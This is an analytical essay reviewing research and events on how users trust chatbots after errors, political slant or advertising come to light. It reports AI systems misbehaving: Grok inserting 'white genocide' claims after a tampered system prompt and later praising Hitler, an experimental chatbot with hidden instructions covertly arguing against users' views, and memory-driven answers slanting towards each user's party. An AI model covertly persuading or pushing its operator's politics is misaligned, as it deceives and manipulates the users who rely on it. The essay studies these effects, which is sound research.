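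Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on whether people doubt an AI's answer, check it and act on it. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as much when they saw a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, because people could tell which answers to check.

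A general warning may do little because it makes readers only slightly more doubtful of every answer. Suppose it leads a reader who isn't worried about slant to think that a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%. If she thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true and the chatbot then says it is true, her estimate rises to 79% instead of 89%. She still has good reason to believe most of what the chatbot tells her.

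Jones and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison between warning people about an adviser's possible errors and letting them discover actual ones. The researchers told all participants that the adviser might not always be correct and asked them to think critically. A bad record significantly reduced the adviser's influence only when participants learned the right answers. Since everyone received the same warning, the difference came from discovering the errors.

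Warnings about errors also seem to reduce persuasion less than warnings about motives do. Orchinik and Rand's warning that a chatbot might be trying to persuade people cut attitude change substantially but barely affected general trust in AI. The passages about bias and error lowered trust, but their effects on belief were less certain. This comparison is suggestive at best, because an article and a conversation give people different opportunities to resist.

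### Errors that nobody notices

People can punish a chatbot only for errors they notice, and they usually ask it about things they don't already know. Jones and colleagues estimated how much harder it was for an LLM to persuade people of a false answer than a true one, using conversations where its previous record couldn't bias the comparison. True answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. The larger advantage came mainly from people who were confidently right and refused to change their answer.

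Even when people reject a false claim, they may not hold it against the LLM. In the third experiment, among people who received no feedback, the LLM won 81% of its disagreements on the first four questions when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet its earlier false claims did not significantly reduce its success on the last question. Without feedback, participants may have treated each disagreement as a difference of opinion instead of a mistake by the LLM.

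Blanchard and colleagues note that people using a company's chatbot are usually trying to finish a task, not judge whether each statement is true. Explanations can make matters worse because they increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. Links to sources help more because they make checking easier. A customer who has received a clear answer has little reason to look for another. In a case against Air Canada, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

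The number of errors people can miss depends partly on how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, updated its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones. The test penalises wrong answers but not refusals, so a model scores better by declining a question than by answering it wrongly. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

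Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly. If it declines the rest, it scores 60. If it guesses wrongly on half of the rest, it scores 40, and a fifth of its responses are false. The share of false responses should be much lower in everyday use, because the test consists of hard questions. But users are also least able to recognise a confident guess on hard questions.

Noticing errors doesn't always drive people away either. Most Americans who get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see inaccuracies there. Yet Haner reports that the share of adults who never get news this way fell from 75% in 2025 to 65% in 2026. Some of the new users may have started before noticing any mistakes, and others may think newspapers and social media are no better.

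### When an error looks like slant

Most of this research is about competence. People are unlikely to see a political side in a formula for predicting students' grades, and Jones and colleagues used questions about physics and probability. A chatbot could therefore lose credibility in these experiments without seeming less neutral. The passage about AI's bias and inaccuracy mentioned both faults, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed to its effects.

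The reason for an error may have little effect on how well a correction works. The paper on source discreditation cites one study in which corrections were equally effective whether they attributed the falsehood to deception or to an honest mistake. The reason should matter more for whether users believe the source's later claims, because evidence of bias, unlike evidence of carelessness, mainly casts doubt on claims that favor one side.

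The direction of the errors gives her some evidence about which it was. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot leans left. Suppose also that neutral and left-leaning chatbots make the same number of errors, but a neutral chatbot's errors favour each side half the time, while a left-leaning chatbot's always favour the left. One error that favours the left raises her estimate to 18%, and three in a row raise it to 47%. If any of the three favours the right, she can rule out a slant of this kind.

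Users notice a biased sample of a chatbot's errors. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments resisted falsehoods best when they were already confident of the truth, and partisans probably know more facts that help their own side. Suppose a chatbot's errors favour Democrats and Republicans equally often, but a Republican notices 40% of the errors that favour Democrats and only 10% of those that favour Republicans. Four out of five errors she notices will then favour Democrats. A Democrat with the opposite pattern would think the same chatbot leans right. Ordinary errors could therefore make people on both sides stop seeing the chatbot as neutral.

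Researchers could test this by showing every participant three errors made by a chatbot and varying only whether the errors all favour the left, all favour the right, or are mixed. They would then ask separately how knowledgeable and how neutral the chatbot seemed, and have it argue for a new claim that suits one side. If people treat errors only as a sign of incompetence, the chatbot should lose the same amount of influence in every group. If they see one-sided errors as a sign of slant, it should lose more when the new claim suits the side its errors favoured.

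## What happened when slant and advertising reached chatbots in use

Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began answering questions about topics such as baseball and sinus treatments with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok on his social network X, where anyone could read the replies. Musk had promoted the same political claim himself.

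Events like these are uncontrolled tests of what happens after a chatbot's slant or advertising is revealed. They involve real users and real scandals, but nobody randomly assigns who hears the news, and other things change at the same time.

### Grok's scandals and Grok's growth

According to SpaceDaily, Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. Chatbots often describe their own instructions wrongly, but xAI partly confirmed this account. The company said that in the early hours of May 14 someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. It also promised to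 publish its system prompts online, which it then did.

xAI had given the same explanation in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. That time, users had discovered instructions that kept Grok from naming Musk as a source of misinformation. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI took it offline for a while. PolitiFact notes that this followed Musk's announcement of an improved Grok, after weeks of complaints by Musk that it repeated the "legacy media".

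People who believe xAI's explanation will conclude that the company guards its chatbot badly, while those who don't will conclude that it is willing to use Grok to promote its owner's politics.

Either discovery might have driven people away, but Grok grew that summer:

- Daily downloads of its iPhone app rose from 52,000 to 197,000 in mid-July, according to MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*.
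- Mobile use rose by nearly 40% in July, according to the venture capital firm a16z.
- Net mobile revenue rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August, according to Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025).

xAI released a more capable model, Grok 4, on July 9, in the same week as the antisemitic posts, and added animated companions on July 14. Suppose Grok had 100 users before July and 140 afterwards. The scandal might have driven nobody away while the new features attracted 40 people, or it might have driven away 20 while the features attracted 60. The total is the same in both cases. The newcomers may also have wanted a companion or a coding assistant, and cared little about its politics.

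### Asking Grok whether something is true

Requests for fact-checks are better evidence than downloads, because someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true is treating it as a judge. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two.

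X users kept asking Grok to check facts after its scandals. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found them doing so in June 2025, a month after the "white genocide" replies. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the same behavior during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East.

But these may not have been the same people. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 requests to Grok from March 7 to May 28, 2025, and found that 76.8% of the users in their data had asked only once. If that is typical, new users could keep the total high even if everyone who lost trust stopped asking.

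The figure probably overstates one-time use, however, because the researchers had only a sample of Grok's replies, in which a frequent user could appear just once. If the sample contained a random one in twenty replies, a person who had asked Grok ten times and appeared in it would have a 79% chance of appearing only once.

Not every request to Grok expresses trust in it. Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% of requests as attempts to verify something and 12.5% as part of a debate. Someone in an argument may call on Grok because she expects her opponent to respect its verdict, whether or not she respects it herself. *Fact-check?* (2026) notes that some users tag the chatbot just to mock the post's author.

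Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Yet both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, and in a survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans saw a left-leaning slant in Grok's unlabelled answers. It is therefore unlikely that Republicans favour Grok because its answers suit them. Musk's reputation is a more plausible reason, though many of them may just follow accounts that use Grok.

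Renault and colleagues also showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier research. Participants' responses split along party lines when they saw Grok's name, but not when they saw Perplexity's. This supports the view that a chatbot's influence is fragile, since a name with political associations made the same kind of message less acceptable to one side. The experiment can't show whether the scandals caused the split, because people already associated Grok with Musk.

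Renault and colleagues' data cover both the May and July scandals, so researchers could use them to better test whether Grok lost authority. Perplexity was available on the same platform and had no comparable scandal. If Grok did lose authority, its share of fact-checking requests should have fallen in the days after each scandal, even if the total number kept rising. The fall should also have been larger among the people most offended by what Grok had said.

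People who rely on Grok might also stop using other sources. Indicator describes a paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections to posts. They used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how active the system would have been without it. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Some users may have replaced the notes with Grok, but a projection from three months of data can't rule out other causes. Bobek and colleagues found that the number of requests to Grok about a post did not predict whether users would also request a note on it.

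### Complaints from the right and the left

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't regulate chatbots used by the public, but with it the president warned the public that some of them may have a left-wing slant. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings about political slant made ChatGPT up to 28% less persuasive.

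Yet Republicans' net trust in AI brands held steady from early 2025 to April 2026 in Morning Consult's polling. This is consistent with the experiment. Many Republicans already suspected ChatGPT of a liberal slant, so they learned little from the order, and others may never have heard of it. Also, Morning Consult asked whether people trusted the brands to do the right thing, and someone can trust a company to do that while thinking its chatbot is biased.

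Reddit posts offer another weak sign that accusations of bias did not damage chatbots' reputation. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the share of posts about perceived bias in the site's main ChatGPT forum fell from 1.6% to 0.5%, while the share about privacy rose from 0.8% to 2.6%. But most people who post there still use ChatGPT, and they may have stopped complaining about bias because they took it for granted.

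Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok's answers had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. A user judging by the answers would therefore have had no more reason to suspect most chatbots after the order than before it.

The most prominent complaint from the left was about the people who run OpenAI. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because of executives' political donations, especially the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to a committee supporting Trump. DiGiuseppe and Robison had found that similar facts about Sam Altman's donations added little to the effect of their warnings.

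The polls can't separate the effect of the QuitGPT campaign from that of everything else Democrats disliked about technology companies that winter. Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell, but that figure is an average for ten brands, most of which the campaign did not target. OpenAI's reputation became much better among Republicans than among Democrats, but Anthropic's public dispute with the Trump administration around the same time also gave Democrats a reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI.

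A boycott is also poor evidence of whether people believe what a chatbot tells them. A person can cancel ChatGPT because she doesn't want to fund its owners and still think its answers about tax cuts are accurate and fair. Another may keep her subscription because she needs it for work but stop believing what it says about politics.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. It said the ads would be labeled, would appear separately from the answers and would not influence them. Users therefore learned that advertisers paid OpenAI, but not that advertisers had paid for particular answers. This is milder than the product placement most experiments have tested. Its effect on trust should depend mainly on whether people believe OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers, which they can't check.

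Average net trust in AI brands fell between October 2025 and April 2026. Ads and QuitGPT both arrived during that time, but trust may have been falling before either. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who used chatbots kept growing. None of these figures is limited to people who saw an ad.

OpenAI first showed the ads in the United States, to adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, which makes a better comparison possible. Suppose that trust in ChatGPT fell by 6 points among these users and by 4 among subscribers to more expensive plans, who saw no ads. The 2-point difference would be an estimate of how much the ads reduced trust, provided that trust would otherwise have fallen equally in both groups. That is doubtful, because people who pay more for a chatbot probably use it differently. OpenAI could get a better estimate by hiding ads from a random group of free users and asking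 them and other free users how impartial ChatGPT seems.

### Why use is a poor measure of authority

A chatbot's influence depends on how many people ask it questions and how much they believe its answers. Suppose 100 people a month ask a chatbot about tax policy, and its answer moves each of them 5 points on an opinion scale. After a scandal, the answer moves each person only 3 points, but a new model has raised the number who ask to 140. Use has grown by 40%, but the total movement has fallen from 500 points to 420, a loss that the company's user figures would not show.

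People have many reasons to use a source they distrust. Grok is built into X, so asking it takes a few seconds, while checking a claim properly might take an hour. Most uses of a chatbot, such as planning a trip or fixing a spreadsheet, don't require political neutrality. Someone who has saved years of conversations in one chatbot also loses something by switching to another.

People may also use a chatbot less for reasons unrelated to its authority, such as a summer break from school or the price of a subscription. Authority would be easier to observe from what people do after they get an answer, such as whether they delete the post they asked about, look for a second source or repeat the claim to someone else.

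The events also differ from the experiments because experimenters make everyone read a warning immediately before a conversation. Many of Grok's users probably never heard about the altered system prompt, and those who did may have forgotten it by the time they next asked a question. A revelation could therefore have a large effect on each person who remembers it without measurably changing a national average.

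### How slanted the answers actually are

A chatbot is more likely to lose its reputation for neutrality if its answers really are slanted, because someone will probably notice eventually. In June 2026, the *Washington Post* published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing social network Gab. Its reporters asked them political questions that researchers had designed. According to AInauten's summary, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides more than 90% of the time. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports the *Post*'s comment that such leanings can conflict with the companies' own promises.

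The *Post* limited each answer to 30 words, so a model that normally explains the left's case and then the right's might have had room only for the first. But Gemini usually fit both sides within the limit, so the limit can't fully explain ChatGPT's result.

The *Post* also questioned the models directly, without the personal history that ChatGPT uses in ordinary conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton tested what happens when that history is included. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the midterm elections. A browser extension sent questions from each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated the slant of each answer from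 −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The models were not told which answers had used memory.

With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. In one of the larger shifts, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democrat. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation like this. Most of the change seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

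The AI judges may have political leanings, but that matters less here than in most audits because the comparison is between scores with memory on and scores with memory off. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far to the left, the difference between those scores stays the same.

On average, memory changed the slant by only about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, which no user would notice in a single answer, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary. The direction of the change still matters for perceived neutrality, because people notice a slant against their own side more readily than one in its favour. A chatbot that leans a little towards each user could therefore seem more neutral to everyone while becoming less so, and a Democrat and a Republican would have to compare their answers to find out.

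Slant can also enter through the websites a chatbot cites, without the developer intending it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked seven chatbots election questions connected with twelve partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site and only one answer identified a site as partisan.

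| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the ranking is unreliable. ChatGPT's true rate on questions like these could be from about 51% to 85%. NewsGuard also chose subjects that the twelve sites covered, so the results don't show how often chatbots cite those sites in ordinary election answers. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

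Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although NewsGuard had chosen six of each. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more articles. A chatbot with no political preference would therefore cite left-leaning sites more often when it searched the web.

NPR, the American public radio network, found a similar problem when it asked ChatGPT about competitive House races. About half of the answers cited a network of sites that promote Democratic candidates. In one case, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a "local news" site whose 16 articles were all about McCann (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). NPR couldn't discover who ran the sites. Google's products avoided promoting them (Huo, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic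 candidates*, 2026), so chatbots don't have to promote such sites.

Readers who switch from chatbots to search engines may not get more reliable information. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that search engines returned only false information more often than chatbots repeated false narratives or failed to challenge them. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did.

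Some audits count slant together with other faults. Forum AI, which has experts grade chatbots' answers, found that four major chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their answers about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that only about 36% of those answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures involved something else. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many answers favour one party.

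### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The audits measured chatbots' output but not its effect on readers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured both over eight weeks, using a chatbot they had built. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used the chatbot for four weeks to get to know it. Some transferred their preferences from the chatbot they normally used.

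The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of two versions of the chatbot. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income, but at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other 1,738 used an unmodified version. At the end, the researchers assigned 632 of this second group to one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

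The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted answers by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention. The researchers had already added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home screen to create more openings.

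Rarity can't be the whole reason, though. Even among people who heard the chatbot's argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open debate.

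The chatbot that persuaded openly seemed far more biased than the one that did so covertly, and it shifted opinions about ten times as much. Seeming neutral evidently didn't make up for the lack of a sustained argument, which favours the view that AI persuades by its arguments. But the two groups heard very different amounts of argument, so the experiment can't show how much more persuasive the open chatbot might have been if it had also seemed neutral. People who already trusted the platform shifted more in response to the hidden arguments than others did (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

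An earlier trial on the same platform suggests that a hidden slant works better once people are discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. It secretly argued to some of them that social media benefits mental health, and gave others a balanced account. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the chatbot's instructions, the difference had shrunk to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant.

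Over the eight weeks, users in the hidden-persuasion group rated their chatbot 0.12 standard deviations more biased than users of the unmodified chatbot rated theirs, and 0.13 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them. These averages include many people who never heard the argument, because being in the group raised the share who heard it by only about 51 percentage points. If the others noticed nothing, the argument made the chatbot seem about 0.24 standard deviations more biased to those it reached.

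Trust did not fall. The estimate was a rise of 0.026 standard deviations, and the confidence interval (−0.035 to 0.087) rules out all but a very small drop. The number of messages didn't measurably change either, but people were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend.

The messages and the measures of general trust showed no sign that people minded, but the ratings of bias and the stated intentions did, though the changes were small. These results show only how people react to a slant they half notice. The researchers had warned everyone at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, but they did not tell the hidden-persuasion group what the chatbot had been doing before asking these questions. Telling a random half of that group, and then asking the whole group the same questions, would have measured the added effect of finding out.

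Ordinary use may offer even fewer opportunities for hidden political persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. A company that wanted more influence would have to make its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue at greater length, and either change would make the slant easier for users and auditors to notice.

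## Experiments and design changes meant to restore trust

When a scandal exposes a chatbot's slant, the developer can apologise, deny the charge, explain what happened, or change the chatbot and invite people to check it. Psychologists call such attempts trust repair, and most of their evidence comes from experiments on people and robots.

### Apologies and denials between people

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared competence violations, where someone fails through lack of ability, with integrity violations, where they fail through dishonesty or self-interest. In the first experiment, 200 students played managers hiring a tax accountant and watched a video of a job interview. The recruiter told the candidate that, according to her references, she had filed a return that understated a client's income. In some versions the references said she hadn't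 known the tax rules, and in others that she had done it on purpose. She then either took the blame, apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

| Accusation | Willingness to hire before it (1–7) | Right after it | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| She did it on purpose | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

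After the accusation of dishonesty, a denial worked much better than an apology, restoring about 86% of the lost willingness to hire compared with about 55%. For incompetence, an apology worked slightly better. These shares are rough because the first two columns come from a pilot study with other students. There was also no group in which the candidate gave no reply, so some of the recovery may have come from hearing any reply at all.

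Kim and colleagues suggest that people interpret the two kinds of failure differently. A good accountant can make a mistake, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. But people assume that an honest accountant never cheats, while a dishonest one behaves well whenever it is useful, so one fraud outweighs many clean returns. An apology is both an admission of guilt and a promise to improve. Admitting a mistake does little harm, and people can believe the promise, but admitting a fraud confirms their worst fear, that the accountant is dishonest.

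In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether she had cheated. When it found that she had, their willingness to hire her was 2.82 if she had denied it and 4.07 if she had apologised. Yet they rated her integrity about equally low in both cases (2.72 and 2.63), so the lie did no further damage to her reputation for honesty. Kim and colleagues worry that this gives guilty people a reason to deny what they did.

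### Whether slant counts as a mistake or a betrayal

A hallucination looks like a competence violation, so admitting it should restore the most trust in the developer. A hidden sponsor looks like an integrity violation. Fuoli et al., in *Denial outperforms apology*, note that specialists in corporate crises have generally recommended apology, whereas experiments on trust between individuals favour denial when someone seems to have abused trust for personal gain. But users can easily catch a chatbot that falsely denies carrying ads, as one of Tang and colleagues' participants found.

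Slant in an AI's answers could be a mistake, if the developer failed to notice unbalanced training data, or dishonesty, if the developer wanted the slant, but the answers may look the same either way. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the accountant filed the same faulty return in both versions, and which response worked depended on the reason given for it. Developers therefore have an incentive to present slant as an accident.

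xAI's response to Grok's "white genocide" replies did roughly this. By blaming an unauthorised change to the instructions, the company denied that it had meant to slant Grok and admitted only to poor control. That should be an effective combination, provided people believe it. It was less believable in May 2025 than it would have been in February, when xAI had first used the same excuse.

### What robots gain by apologising

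*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert's meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the average gain over making no repair "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

Trust is even harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that kept making mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. The experiment had 240 participants, and the robot made three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). None of the four responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief that it meant well, but not their belief in its ability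 or integrity. Denials worked worst, which is to be expected if people saw the mistakes as failures of competence.

Promising to improve can reduce trust further if the system fails again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that did not respond. xAI promised stricter reviews in May 2025, but by July its chatbot Grok was praising Hitler.

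Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, found that a robot's apologies also worked better on people who thought it could have feelings. They asked 400 people to check boxes that a virtual warehouse robot picked. In four of the five groups, the robot picked the wrong box three times out of ten. For each extra point of feeling people attributed to the robot, trust held up 0.44 points better after an apology, compared with 0.15 points when the robot stayed silent. Esterwood and Robert conclude that denials also worked better on these people, but the difference from silence could easily be chance (p = .15).

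An apology is an awkward way for a chatbot to restore trust that came from the machine heuristic. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it has no motives or feelings has little reason to think it is sorry.

The amount of trust that returns varies. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot first succeeded at a task, then failed, then apologised with a sad face. The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. In the delivery task, this returned trust to its level before the robot had done anything, apparently because its early success had raised trust above that level. Trust in the robot's manner recovered more readily than trust in its competence.

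*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) is the robot study closest to the problem of slant. A partner led people into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken a faster, riskier route to put the mission first. Admitting the error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness, while admitting the choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability, not its perceived goodwill or integrity. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot. Similarly, a developer that honestly explained a deliberate slant might convince people that it is competent but not that it is fair.

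Compensation may restore trust better than words alone. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that people judged a robot's moral violations more severely than its other failures, and that compensation was the most effective repair. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot that gave a slanted answer might be to supply the argument it left out.

Most of these studies measured trust by questionnaire minutes after the repair, so they can't show whether any recovered trust lasts. Fewer studies measured behaviour. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment in which people chose whether to follow a robot out of a building during a simulated emergency. The timing of the robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it.

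### Chatbots that admit their mistakes

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, 120 people made small talk with a chatbot called Drew, which then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Either Drew, an expert chatbot or a webpage then corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in it about equally, but people corrected by Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 when the expert chatbot made the correction and 4.76 when the webpage did. Some took Drew's correction as a sign of honesty.

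The researchers measured trustworthiness only at the end, and every participant saw a correction, so the experiment can't show whether Drew regained lost trust or never lost any. Drew also corrected itself unprompted, whereas companies usually respond only after someone else exposes the problem.

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) included bias among the chatbot mistakes it studied. The 162 participants were shown short conversations containing a mistake and chose between apologies for it. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving and teamwork, and she asked whether it would have told a boy the same. In the others, it invented a citation or got a reservation time wrong. People generally preferred apologies that explained the cause, but for the biased advice they favoured one that acknowledged the harm. For the invented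 citation they had no clear preference.

Participants said they would trust the chatbot's next answer more after it gave a wrong time than after it showed bias or invented a citation. Trust did not differ significantly between the last two. People may therefore not see a hallucination as a simple competence violation. A made-up source looks a lot like a lie, even if the chatbot did not intend to deceive anyone.

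These results concern imagined reactions to gender bias, and participants did not rate their trust before and after an apology. When asked to explain how responsible chatbots are for what they do, about 31% pointed to the people behind them. For such users, only the developer could credibly apologize for a chatbot's slant.

### Developers' measurements of their own bias

Developers have mostly tried to show that their models are neutral. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of its models that used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Another OpenAI model graded the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and political opinions presented as the chatbot's own. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use showed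 any sign of political bias.

The 0.01% figure is low partly because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one response in 200 is political, 0.01% of all responses is 2% of the political ones. Even 2% is hard to reconcile with the *Washington Post*'s later test, in which most of ChatGPT's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. But the two tests used different models and questions, and they looked for different things.

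Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help on opposite sides of an issue, such as an essay for a policy and one against it. A model passed if it helped both sides equally well.

| Model | Pairs that Anthropic's test scored as even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
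| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to do the grading, but released the questions and method so that others could repeat the test. Two competitors' models also ranked above Anthropic's, which makes the results somewhat more believable.

Yet Americans surveyed by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw a left-leaning slant in Grok's answers. Both results can be right, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for each side on request and still lean left when someone asks an open question about the death penalty. Users mostly judge a chatbot by its answers to their own questions, so a high score on paired essays may do little to make it seem neutral. Neither company reported whether publishing its results changed how users saw its chatbot.

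Developers can also publish their system prompts, as xAI did, so that outsiders can check them for slanted instructions. But outsiders can't use a prompt to detect slant that comes from training, and they have to trust that the company really uses the published prompt.

### Whether anyone can certify neutrality

Under the earlier model, a developer can't certify its own neutrality, because a company with a slanted chatbot has as much reason to call it neutral as a company with a neutral one. The claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Outsiders can measure neutrality instead, but how much that helps depends on what people think of them.

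Suppose a revelation has left a reader 10% confident that a chatbot is neutral, and that a competent audit clears 95% of neutral chatbots and 10% of slanted ones. If she fully trusts the auditor, a pass raises her confidence to 51%. In the earlier example, she would have needed about 44 clean answers to reach that level. If she thinks there is an even chance that the auditor would clear any chatbot, whether or not it was slanted, perhaps because the developer is paying for the audit, her confidence rises only to 16%.

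If she instead suspects that the auditor dislikes the company and might fail the chatbot regardless of its behavior, a pass raises her confidence to 51%. The strength of her suspicion makes no difference, because a hostile auditor would never have passed the chatbot. A developer accused of a left-wing slant would therefore gain more from opening its chatbot to conservative critics than from hiring a respected consultancy, though it would also take a larger risk.

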